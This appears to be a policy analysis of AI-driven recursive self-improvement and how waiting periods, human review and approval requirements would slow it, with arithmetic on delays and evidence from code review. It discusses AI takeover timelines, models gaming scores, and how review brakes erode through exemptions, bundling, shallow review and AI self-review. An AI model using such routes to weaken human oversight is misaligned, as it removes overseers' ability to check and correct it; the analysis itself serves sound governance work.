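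The project had already changed its method over the summer. It used to extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long that gain takes to double. Such a forecast is sensitive to the latest figures, which partly explains the big revision in November. It also estimates when the loop might close, while r concerns what happens afterwards.

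In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on r. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress and thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. These are serious people changing their minds for good reasons, but they are all responding to largely the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

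For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers know more about the current systems, but they have chosen to work at places that expect those systems to be transformative.

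Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The proportion is probably lower in the field as a whole, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and many had published on the subject or came through the interviewers' own network. One academic predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." This is a reason to make any human approval a legal requirement, whatever the value of r.

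### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct way to find r would be to hold a company's compute fixed, let AI do all the research, and time each doubling of software. Even this would be slow if r is close to 1. After ten doublings, the doubling time would fall by about 30% with an r of 1.05 and rise by about 40% with an r of 0.95. At three months per doubling, the pace Forethought assumes for recent software, ten doublings take two and a half years. METR's interval for a single year's acceleration is much too wide to show a 3% change in doubling time per doubling. An r of 1.4 would be detectable far sooner but would also leave less time to respond.

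Measuring the parts of r separately is more practical. To measure the elasticity of substitution, companies would need to record how much compute and labour each research project used and what it achieved. The compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one third with real figures. A company could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing their results.

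It would also help to know how often improvements found in small experiments also work in large models, because if they usually do, labour can replace a lot of compute. The evidence is mixed. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, but the Claude agents' results on supervising stronger models didn't transfer cleanly to production. Companies presumably know their own success rates and could share them with an outside evaluator. To help estimate β, they could also record how much research each successive gain in efficiency took.

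Measuring AI's contribution to labour has become harder. The obvious method is a trial that randomly allows or forbids AI on each task, but METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit the most from AI, so the trial underestimates the speedup. Surveys are easier to run, but METR (2026) found in May that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions about their own productivity. Tests of the models have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in a November post that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

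Eth and Davidson recommended in 2025 that companies measure their software progress continuously and show the results to trusted outsiders. They also suggested committing to stay below some multiple of the recent pace, such as five times, unless specific protections were in place. Anthropic has since adopted a threshold of twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had reached an early warning threshold by July.

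A threshold based on speed can trigger a response without anyone knowing r, which is a considerable advantage. But a regulator can't use it to determine whether a further speedup is coming or the burst is nearly over. METR has seen more of the relevant data than any other outsider, including the parts Anthropic redacted. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

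## How much a waiting period or human review would slow it

The AI feedback loop moves in steps, because a company has to finish a better model before that model can do any research. A waiting period or human review makes each step longer. The equation behind r instead treats progress as a smooth curve on which every improvement helps immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) analyzes the effect of the steps and finds that their length, the generation time, matters in a way that the smooth equation doesn't show.

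### Why a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth

If r is above 1, capability in the smooth equation becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord calls this a *singularity*, in the purely mathematical sense that the curve has a vertical asymptote. Eth and Davidson's imaginary company reached one after eight months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite, since something would stop the process first. But a loop that followed such a curve even part of the way would make most of its progress in the last few weeks.

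Ord's version counts trips round the loop. Aₙ is the AI's capability after n trips, and Tₙ is the generation time of trip n. According to the Singularity Theorem, capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if

1. the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
2. the improvements from all the trips add up to infinity.

Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many trips fit into that time, which requires the generation times to have a finite sum. The improvements must also not shrink so fast that capability stays below some ceiling. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the time runs out.

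If every trip takes at least three months, at most 12 fit into three years, so capability is still finite at the end, however high r is. To reach a singularity, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, take two years altogether, but the total for trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit. In Ord's most extreme comparison, an AI whose capability A is multiplied by 2^A on every trip never reaches a singularity if generation times shrink as 1/n, while an AI that gains a tiny and diminishing amount each time does reach one if they shrink as 1/n^1.01.

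The theorem limits the number of steps but not their size. Suppose each trip around the loop adds the square of the current capability, which corresponds to an r of 2. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. With a fixed generation time of three months, those five trips take 15 months. Capability stays finite, but that is not very reassuring for anyone worried about losing control of AI. Growth of this kind is much faster than exponential, and Ord considers it the default outcome once r is above 1 and the loop has steps.

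The example also shows why Ord insists on measuring generation time as well as doubling time. The first generation doubles capability in three months. By the fifth, capability doubles every eight days on average, even though a generation still takes three months. A regulator who watched only doubling times might conclude that the approval requirement had stopped working.

Ord thinks it "highly unlikely" that companies can bring the time between AI generations arbitrarily close to zero. Faster training might shorten it for a while, but at some point it would stop falling. On this view, a minimum exists even without a law, and an approval requirement would only raise it.

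An approval requirement also sets a minimum cycle time only for the feedback loops it covers. Ord lists several loops, from designing better chips to an AI changing its own scaffolding. A waiting period for new models would not cover the scaffolding loop, which might take only an afternoon per cycle. That loop probably fails the theorem's other condition, because there must be some limit to how much better scaffolding can get out of the same model. It could still produce a lot of progress before reaching that limit.

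### If the loop stops and waits

How much time an approval requirement adds depends on what happens while approval is pending. The three examples below use invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and aren't forecasts.

In the simplest case, all work on the next model stops until the waiting period or review ends. Suppose that each new model halves the time needed to develop the next, from six months to three, then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The table shows the month in which each new model becomes available for research.

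| Model | No gate | 14-day gate | 3-month gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 11.9 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 26.6 |

The 14-day gate makes the five trips about 20% longer, and the three-month gate more than doubles their length. The longer gate slows later trips proportionally more, making the first one and a half times as long and the fifth nine times as long. Without a gate, all the trips after the fifth, even infinitely many, would take only another 11 days in total, while with the three-month gate each would take at least three months.

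Amodei's waiting period doesn't fit this picture, which is probably what people have in mind when they imagine an approval requirement as a brake. The picture would be accurate if the rule stopped all capabilities research while someone considered the new model, but his waiting period lets the research continue. It would also be roughly accurate if each model were so much better than the last that the old one contributed almost nothing, but the difference between today's models is smaller than that.

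### If research continues with older models

Under the lag that elifland and romeo describe, a company may keep working, but only with models that are at least a certain age. The speed of progress then depends on how capable AI was when the wait began. If A(t) is capability at time t and L is the wait, the simplest equation is

growth at time t = k × A(t − L)

Without a wait, capability grows exponentially at the rate k. With one, it still settles into exponential growth, but at a lower rate s. Substituting A = e^(st) into the equation gives

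s = k × e^(−sL)

The unknown s appears on both sides, so one has to solve this numerically. The table shows how much of the original growth rate is left.

| Growth without a gate | 14-day wait | 3-month wait | 9-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 a year (doubles every 8.3 months) | 96% | 82% | 63% |
| k = 4 a year (doubles every 2.1 months) | 87% | 57% | 35% |
| k = 40 a year (doubles every 6 days) | 48% | 17% | 8% |

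A wait therefore slows a fast takeoff by a much larger proportion than a slow one, as the AI Futures Project claims for its nine-month rule. The number of months it adds varies much less. If capability has to grow tenfold, a three-month wait stretches the time needed from about 28 months to 34 when k = 1, and from 7 months to 12 when k = 4.

These figures probably overstate how much a wait would slow the current loop, because they are calculated for a loop with no existing delay. If k is 4 and the loop already has a three-month delay, adding three more months would leave 75% of the current growth rate, not 57%.

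They may understate the effect if r is well above 1. Ord shows that a fixed delay rules out a singularity in this kind of equation too. If r is 2, far above Forethought's middle estimate of 1.05, the other numbers can be chosen so that capability becomes infinite after 12 months without a delay. With a three-month wait at the start, capability reaches only about 2.7 times its starting level by month 12. It reaches ten times that level after about 20 months instead of 11, and growth is still accelerating.

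### If people have to do part of the work

A rule might instead require people to understand each change, or to take some of the decisions themselves. Let h be the share of the original work that must still happen at human speed, and suppose AI does the rest s times faster. Then

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

and it can never exceed 1/h. This is Amdahl's law again, which Liang applied to work that AI can't do. Here people do the work because a rule says so.

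If people must still do 5% of the work (h = 5%), the whole project can go at most 20 times faster. Speeding up the AI's part by 10, 100 or 1,000 times makes the project 6.9, 17 or 19.6 times faster, respectively. A project that used to take people 40 weeks would still need two weeks of their time, however fast the AI is. Those two weeks are a minimum generation time of the kind that Ord's theorem requires.

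The rule would slow research only slightly today. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, keeping 5% of the work at human speed reduces this to a little over 1.6. The slowdown grows as AI improves, without anyone having to decide when to apply it. This is also true of a waiting period, but a waiting period lasts as long for a trivial improvement as for a huge one, while the human work takes longer when there is more to understand.

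The limit holds only if people work at human speed. An engineer who asks an AI to summarize each change will get through the 5% much faster, which raises the limit. If summaries cut the time by four-fifths, the maximum speedup rises from 20 times to 100 times.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The most detailed published estimates are for waiting periods. In the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei, Lifland gives median delays for two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and so could do nearly all white-collar work.

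| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The project assumes that the 60-to-90-day waiting rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland rightly calls this generous, since no such law exists yet and Amodei's version would cover only models "with significantly greater capabilities". A rule that started in the summer might miss much of the takeoff it was meant to slow, because Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

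Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or a little over four months. That is in the same range, although superintelligence is a later milestone. By comparison, Larsen and Dean expect a 15% compute cap to cause a delay of about a year.

The delays are much closer to the example with older models than to the one where work stops. The project's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is July 2027, about 6.5 months from the start of January. A delay of 3.5 months would mean progress at 65% of the original pace on average, a delay of five months 57%, and a delay of four weeks 88%. With k = 4, the equation for older models gives nearly the same percentages for waits of 60 days (65%), 90 days (57%) and 14 days (87%).

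The match is closer than the method justifies. Subtracting medians is crude, k = 4 was chosen for convenience and not estimated, and the project's model has accelerating growth. Still, it is hard to get similar results if the loop stops during each wait. If a company improved its model once a month and halted for 60 days each time, the halts would add 14 months over seven improvements.

#### Why the delay is only one or two waits

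Both waiting periods delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by roughly the length of the wait, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about twice the wait or somewhat less.

Suppose that AI currently makes research m times faster than people could manage alone, and that m grows by 10% a month. With a one-month wait, researchers use models that are a month out of date, so they work about 10% more slowly and each month's progress takes about 10% longer. With a two-month wait it takes about 20% longer. Adding this up over the whole takeoff gives

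delay ≈ L × ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₀ is the speedup from AI when the rule starts and m₁ is the speedup just before the milestone. (The formula works best for short waits and gives too much for long ones.)

The total delay equals one wait if AI help becomes 2.7 times as strong, and two waits if it becomes 7.4 times as strong. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast at the start, research would be nearly five times as fast by the first milestone and around 13 times as fast by the second. These numbers are plausible for the AI Futures Project's median case, but they come from the rough formula, not from the project.

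The delay from a waiting period grows only with the logarithm of how strong AI help becomes. If that help became 1,000 times as strong, a 14-day wait would still add only about three months, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. Anthropic's rule therefore wouldn't become a strong brake even if takeoff were explosive. A longer wait is much more effective, since the delay rises almost in proportion to it. This supports the project's advice to lengthen the waiting period and Amodei's wish to let an agency extend it "substantially".

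Growth in computing power and continued human research also keep the delays short. The project's model takes the growth in computing power as given, at about 180% a year. If a wait adds five months, the company has roughly one and a half times as much computing power at the end of them as at the start, which helps it recover some of the lost progress. People also continue their own research during the wait and can prepare ideas for the new model to work on afterward.

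#### What this implies for approval

Requiring approval for new models has much the same effect as a waiting period if research continues during the review. If reviews take 60 days on average and no queue forms, the estimates for a 60-day wait are a fair guide. A company whose reviewers approve each model in a week should expect a delay of perhaps one or two weeks over the whole takeoff, however thorough the reviews are.

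The estimates don't cover refusals. Refusing a model indefinitely freezes AI help at the level of the last approved model, so further progress depends on people, chips and that older model. A freeze might add years where a waiting period adds months, and an approval requirement therefore slows progress mostly through refusals. If nearly every review ends in approval, a fixed wait of the same length slows progress as much and costs less.

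The estimates also don't apply to approval of each change to code or training. Those reviews slow all research, including work with older models, and they can form a queue. The example with a human share is a better guide to their effect. The slowdown depends on how many hours people must spend on review, which the rule would have to specify.

### A model with human accountability

A different forecast includes such human work directly. In a model built with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, starts from the AI Futures Project's latest one but divides AI research into three steps:

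1. Researchers run small experiments, and their judgement determines how good the experiments are.
2. The company takes the best small result and runs it at full scale. *Transfer* is the share of the gain that survives.
3. The full-scale result improves the measured score, but what the company really wants is a better or more innovative model. *Validity* describes how well the score reflects that.

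Skill at improving transfer and skill at improving validity are both kinds of *research taste*, the judgement that lets a good researcher pick the right experiments. An AI can learn to improve transfer more easily, because a company soon gets clear feedback on whether a small result works at scale. Validity is much harder to measure, because a model can game the score and only real use will reveal the problem.

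In the AI Futures Project's model, AI taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but assumes only 0.5 standard deviations for validity. With no brake, the lower rate delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI to February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations, the date is June 2027, close to the project's own date.

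One assumption about an almost unmeasured skill therefore moves the date by 20 months, at least four times as much as a 60-to-90-day wait does in the AI Futures Project's estimates. The wait still matters, because the rule of thumb gives a similar number of extra months under either assumption, provided AI help has to be about equally strong by the time the milestone arrives. Four extra months are just a smaller proportional gain when the milestone is already two years away.

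The model also tracks how much time researchers spend writing code, judging experiments and overseeing agents. For pacing, ronbodkin proposes giving them additional work, on the assumption that a rule requires human accountability and understanding. This is closer to an approval requirement than any waiting period is, because a person has to know what the AI did and answer for it.

How much such a rule slows progress should depend on which skill is scarce. If AI learns to judge validity quickly, the requirement keeps people in work they would otherwise leave, and the slowdown could be very large. By the arithmetic above, research that AI could speed up a hundredfold would go only 17 times faster if 5% of it had to stay at human speed. If AI learns to judge validity slowly, people are still deciding which results are worth having. A researcher who spends a day a week studying what the agents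 did has a fifth less time for those decisions, so progress slows by at most about a fifth. The slowdown may be smaller because understanding the agents' work improves the decisions.

Human accountability would therefore delay a slow takeoff only a little and a fast one much more, which is what proponents want. It depends more than a waiting period does on people doing the work properly. An auditor can more easily check that a company waited 60 days than that an engineer understood a change.

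There is a decent argument that AI self-improvement would be slow even without an approval requirement. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's view that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If that is right, developers would already have to wait for data from customers, and an approval requirement that let customers use the model in the meantime would add little further delay. But AI research is largely coding and experiments, so an AI might get very good at it before running short of data from elsewhere.

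### What would narrow the range

To estimate the slowdown, it is most useful to know how much worse last month's model is at research. If models improve slowly, a company loses little by using an old one while it waits for approval. The benchmark *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) comes close to measuring this gap. The tested model acts as a researcher on eight open-ended problems. It designs experiments and decides what to try next, while a separate AI, the same for every tested model, writes and runs the code. This separates research taste from coding skill.

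The score is a multiplier on computing power, so a model that matches an expert's result with half the experimental compute gets a 2. The 24 human experts, at least two per problem, set the baseline with their best attempt at each problem. Of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored highest, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

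At the recent rate, a model that is 90 days old needs about twice as much experimental compute as the newest one to get the same result. By Greenblatt's formula, a 90-day wait would therefore slow software progress by about 27%, and a 14-day wait would slow it by about 5%. With the older doubling time of 14 months, a 90-day wait would slow it by about 6%. These figures leave out the new model's advantage in coding, and they apply only where AI chooses the experiments. People still choose them for much of the work.

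Sherburn also measures progress by final scores on the tasks, where frontier models show no change in trend and double every 14.6 months. The two results are compatible, because a small gain in score can save a lot of compute if the last few points take the most compute to reach. The compute multiplier is the better measure for judging a gate because it is closer to what a company would lose. But the 95% interval for its doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, and the trend is less than a year old and may not last.

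*TasteVal* can't settle the dispute over validity because it gives the model a fixed problem and a score to aim for, and the dispute is about whether the score was worth aiming for. To measure that, a company could ask its researchers and its models to predict which improvements users would still value six months later, and then wait. But the answer might arrive after the loop had closed.

Until AI contributes more to research, a waiting period can at most remove the speedup that AI provides now. The most extreme wait is a ban on using AI for AI research, which the AI Futures Project mentioned as an option in August. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's estimates imply, a complete ban would slow a company to about 59% of its current pace. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, the company would keep at least 70% of its current pace.

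Anthropic could use its own 14-day rule, which Amodei has called an experiment, to measure how much a waiting period slows research. Its capabilities researchers use the old model for two weeks before switching to the new one. The company could record and publish how many experiments they finish, how much compute each useful result takes, and how much both change after the switch. It would need data from several models to separate the effect from ordinary variation, and some researchers may skew the comparison by postponing work that they expect the new model to do better. Even so, the results would be direct evidence about a waiting period at a company whose AI already does much of the research.

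The effect of human review depends on how many hours it takes, which is not yet known. A company could measure this by having engineers study a sample of AI-written changes to its training code until they could explain each one without help, then comparing the time taken with the time needed to do the work by hand. That ratio would be an estimate of h. If h were 5%, requiring this level of understanding would cap progress at 20 times the human pace. If it were 0.5%, the cap would be 200 times, and a 60-day wait might well slow progress more than review would.

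## What happens when approval becomes the slowest step

Human review limits the pace of self-modification only if people keep spending time on it when everything else is waiting for them. By then, the company has a strong reason to change the approval process. Software companies have faced a milder version of this problem since AI began writing much of their code, and their experience is probably the best evidence of how an AI company would respond.

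### How the queue grows

Suppose a company's reviewers can approve 100 changes a week. In the simplest textbook queue, where changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time from submission to approval, in weeks, is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 new changes a week, approval takes two working hours. With 95 it takes a full working day, and with 99 it takes a week, so delays become serious before the reviewers are overloaded. At 150 a week the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 50 every week. After a year, a new change will take six months to be approved.

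Once its reviewers are overloaded, the company adopts 100 changes a week no matter how many its AI proposes. If all the changes are equally useful, the company makes two-thirds of the progress it could have made by adopting every proposal when the AI proposes 150 a week, and a tenth when it proposes 1,000.

Each day of delay also loses more progress as AI speeds up research. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, stopping the whole loop for a day loses 1.7 days of progress at the old pace. At 20 times as fast, stopping for a three-day weekend loses two months of progress at that pace.

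Proposals are already multiplying. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that agents at OpenAI produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. If a person needs a third of a day to check a day's worth of that output, checking all of it would take the whole working day. Queues can form elsewhere too. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

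### Keeping the queue or hiring more reviewers

A company could accept the queue, and its reviewers would sensibly start with the most promising changes. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 changes a week and the best 100 contain half of the total benefit. Approving only those 100 would slow progress by half, even though 90% of the changes go unapproved. If the gate applies to adopting changes and not to experimenting with them, the AI can also try many versions of an idea and submit only the best. Limiting the number of approvals therefore limits progress less than it appears to. Even so, keeping the queue preserves all the time humans spend on review, and it slows the loop more than any other option the company has.

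Doubling the number of reviewers doubles the company's capacity to 200 changes a week, which clears the backlog from 150 proposals. But the company has to keep hiring as proposals increase. Someone who used to review other people's code for five hours a week would need 40 hours to keep up with Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. If proposals doubled every six months, the company would need 64 times as many reviewers after three years, and all of them would have to know the code well enough to judge it.

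Hiring more reviewers weakens the brake because it lets more changes through, but each change still gets as much attention as before. Hiring is probably the most acceptable way to shorten the queue for anyone who wants approval to catch mistakes as well as slow development.

### Spending less time on each change

Reviewers can also read faster. Cutting review time from 15 minutes per change to five triples their capacity, and nobody has to amend a rule or mention the speedup.

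Something like this seems to be happening in code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August. Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Many more developers felt increased pressure to hurry than felt reduced pressure. One developer said people "want an approval, they don't want a review." About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 47% said this happened more often than before, while 19% said it happened less often.

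The survey had a response rate of about 9%, and people with strong feelings about code review may have been more likely to answer. It found no clear increase in changes that went through before a developer who wanted to review them could, so the problem there seems to be shallow review more than missing review.

Trellis (2026) published figures from its own engineering team that are consistent with this. Monthly merged changes rose 55%, but human review comments rose only 19%, so each change received about 23% fewer comments. That could mean reviewers were paying less attention, or that the code had fewer faults.

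Data from public projects are harder to interpret. AI-written changes there do not wait longer than human ones, although one might expect them to if human review were causing long delays. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time to merge was shorter for agents' changes in every month of its data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from every agent it examined were also merged faster on average, although changes from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), found that reviews of changes by OpenAI's Codex agent took about a tenth as long as reviews of human changes, and questioned how deep the Codex reviews were.

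Quick approval doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since agents may get the smaller and simpler jobs. Hobby projects on GitHub also have little in common with a frontier company's training code. People who do review AI-written code seem to work slightly harder on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written changes get no review at all. Projects most likely examine some changes properly and approve many others with little or no scrutiny, which would explain the short waits.

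### Exempting some changes

A company can also decide openly which changes need human review. Public projects already do this informally. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, in projects that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of their refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by humans, the share was 8–14% for every type. The overall share of agents' changes that skipped review fell steadily over the study period, so projects can tighten review as well as loosen it.

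Better sorting could let many more changes through with the same amount of human attention. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 agent-written changes, 28% of which merged instantly. It used simple clues, such as file type and the size of the change, to predict which ones would take a lot of work to review. Reviewers with time to look at only a fifth of the changes could catch 69% of these high-effort ones. In the example above, reviewing only a fifth of all changes would let 500 through each week instead of 100.

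The changes that take the most effort to review aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have stopped a live service from authenticating anyone. Small changes can also have a large effect on the speed of AI progress. Changing one number in the settings of a training run might improve the next model more than 2,000 lines of new tooling would.

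To keep the approval requirement working as a brake, a regulator would have to limit exemptions to changes that don't help with AI research, such as corrections to a help page. A company would gain more from an exemption for routine improvements to its training code. These improvements are numerous and usually harmless individually, but together they make up a good part of the software progress that the requirement is supposed to slow.

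### Putting more into each approval

If a rule requires approval for every change, a company can also make each change bigger. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 60% of developers said they encountered oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. This can happen without anyone trying to avoid review, because AI writes a lot of code quickly and people submit it in large pieces.

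Large changes get less scrutiny per line. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes how the usual file-by-file method stopped working. A single AI-written change often touched the underlying logic, configuration, tests and user interface, so reviewers had to work out its purpose from disconnected fragments. As changes grew, they spent more time moving between files than thinking about what the code would do.

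Bundling changes into one approval request weakens the brake even more, because the brake limits the number of rounds of self-improvement but not the size of each. Suppose a regulator allows 12 approvals a year. If each approved bundle improves the software by 5%, the software is 1.8 times as good after a year. With the same 12 approvals in the regulator's log, it is 3.1 times as good if the bundles double in size and each brings 10%, and 130 times as good if each brings 50%.

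A company that bundles several changes into one approval request has to develop them all before any is approved. In principle, this prevents the later changes from benefiting from the earlier ones, but programmers routinely build on changes that are still pending. If researchers may run unapproved code as long as they call it an experiment, AI can go through several rounds of self-improvement within a single bundle. A rule would need to cover using unapproved changes in further research as well as adopting them.

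Requiring approval before a new model's first use works better here, because the company can't get the model's help until it is approved. The company can still try to make each model a bigger advance than the last. Its researchers would go without the improvements in the meantime, but that may be worthwhile if approval takes a long time.

### Having AI do the reviewing

AI review removes the limit because a company can run thousands of AI reviewers at once. Anthropic's tool takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25 per review. That is longer than the 15-minute human review, but a company with enough chips can review 10,000 changes in the same 20 minutes. At those prices, reviewing 10,000 changes a week would cost at most $250,000, which is a small expense for a frontier AI company.

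The tool seems useful as a check. Before Anthropic introduced it, 16% of changes received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. Anthropic published these figures in a product announcement, but they describe its own code. In March, the tool couldn't approve changes, and Anthropic described approval as "still a human call."

In July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that Claude now fully reviews some changes to the outer layers of the product. A human "code owner" still has to approve critical changes to the core. The team took more than six months to reach this point. It began with human review of every change, then dropped that review for particular files once Claude was catching all the issues in them. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of tests that later versions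 of the reviewer must pass. Wu said the general aim is a world in which "humans don't need to be in the loop."

The Claude Code example shows how a brake can disappear through a series of sensible decisions. If Claude catches everything a person would catch in a certain file, the person's review takes time without improving the check. A product team has no reason to keep that delay, and only someone who wanted the delay for its own sake would object. Claude Code is a product for programmers, though, and the conversation didn't establish that Claude approves changes to the code that trains Anthropic's models.

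Keeping a human reviewer in charge but giving them AI help has a smaller effect. Newman and colleagues found that 68% of the developers they asked thought AI made their reviews faster, and 11% thought it made them slower. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. This suggests that faster reviewing hasn't been enough to absorb the extra code, though it doesn't show that the tools fail, because a heavy workload probably drives people to use AI.

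Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues describe a mid-sized company where managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review. Another company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code. By contrast, guidelines from Debian, the volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every change. Organisations under similar pressure can evidently make very different choices, though Debian has no investors pressing it to release quickly.

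AI review has been less impressive on public projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 changes by coding agents and found that 45% of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors also abandoned more of the changes reviewed only by AI. For now, this is a reason to doubt that replacing people with AI always gets more work through. But projects that leave reviewing to AI may care less about the changes, the tools have probably improved since, and a frontier company can build a much better reviewer than a typical open-source project uses.

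### A fixed wait under the same pressure

Faster reviews and shorter queues don't shorten a fixed waiting period, because it involves neither. A company can reduce the effect of the wait by putting more into each model or by arguing that some of its work falls outside the rule. Otherwise, someone has to decide to shorten the wait.

Anthropic can easily shorten its 14-day wait because it set the rule itself. The temptation to do so should grow as each new model becomes more useful, especially if a rival has no such rule. But cutting the wait from 14 days to seven is a single decision, and an outsider can ask who made it and why, whereas reviews shrink from 15 minutes to five through thousands of small choices that nobody records. If a law set the wait, a company could shorten it only by breaking the law or persuading someone to change it.

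A mandatory wait therefore looks like a more durable brake. Combining it with human review would also help the reviewers. If the model has to wait 60 days anyway, finishing the review in ten gains nothing, so there is little reason to rush. The pressure returns near the end of the wait, which becomes the deadline for the review.

### Approval against a deadline

If a review isn't finished by its deadline, the rule determines what happens next. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before their release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, that the centre couldn't block a release and that developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time. The requirement would then be effective only to the extent that the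 centre had the staff and tools to keep up.

A backlog would lead to models being released before their evaluations were finished, rather than delaying them, if companies could release a model once its review deadline passed. If the agency could evaluate ten models a year and companies submitted 30, 20 would come out without a finished evaluation and none would be late. A company could exploit this without weakening the approval requirements, by submitting more models than the agency could handle.

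Khan adds that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. The agency might therefore run out of time while still working out how to do the test. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed. OpenAI's proposal concerns public release, so it wouldn't slow a company that used a new model privately for research. But lawmakers writing a rule for private use might well copy the deadline, because companies would ask for protection against endless delay.

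#### The dispute over drug approvals

American drug regulation is an example of approval under time pressure. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency works to deadlines of six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggesting that deadlines for drug review can lead to unsafe approvals. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

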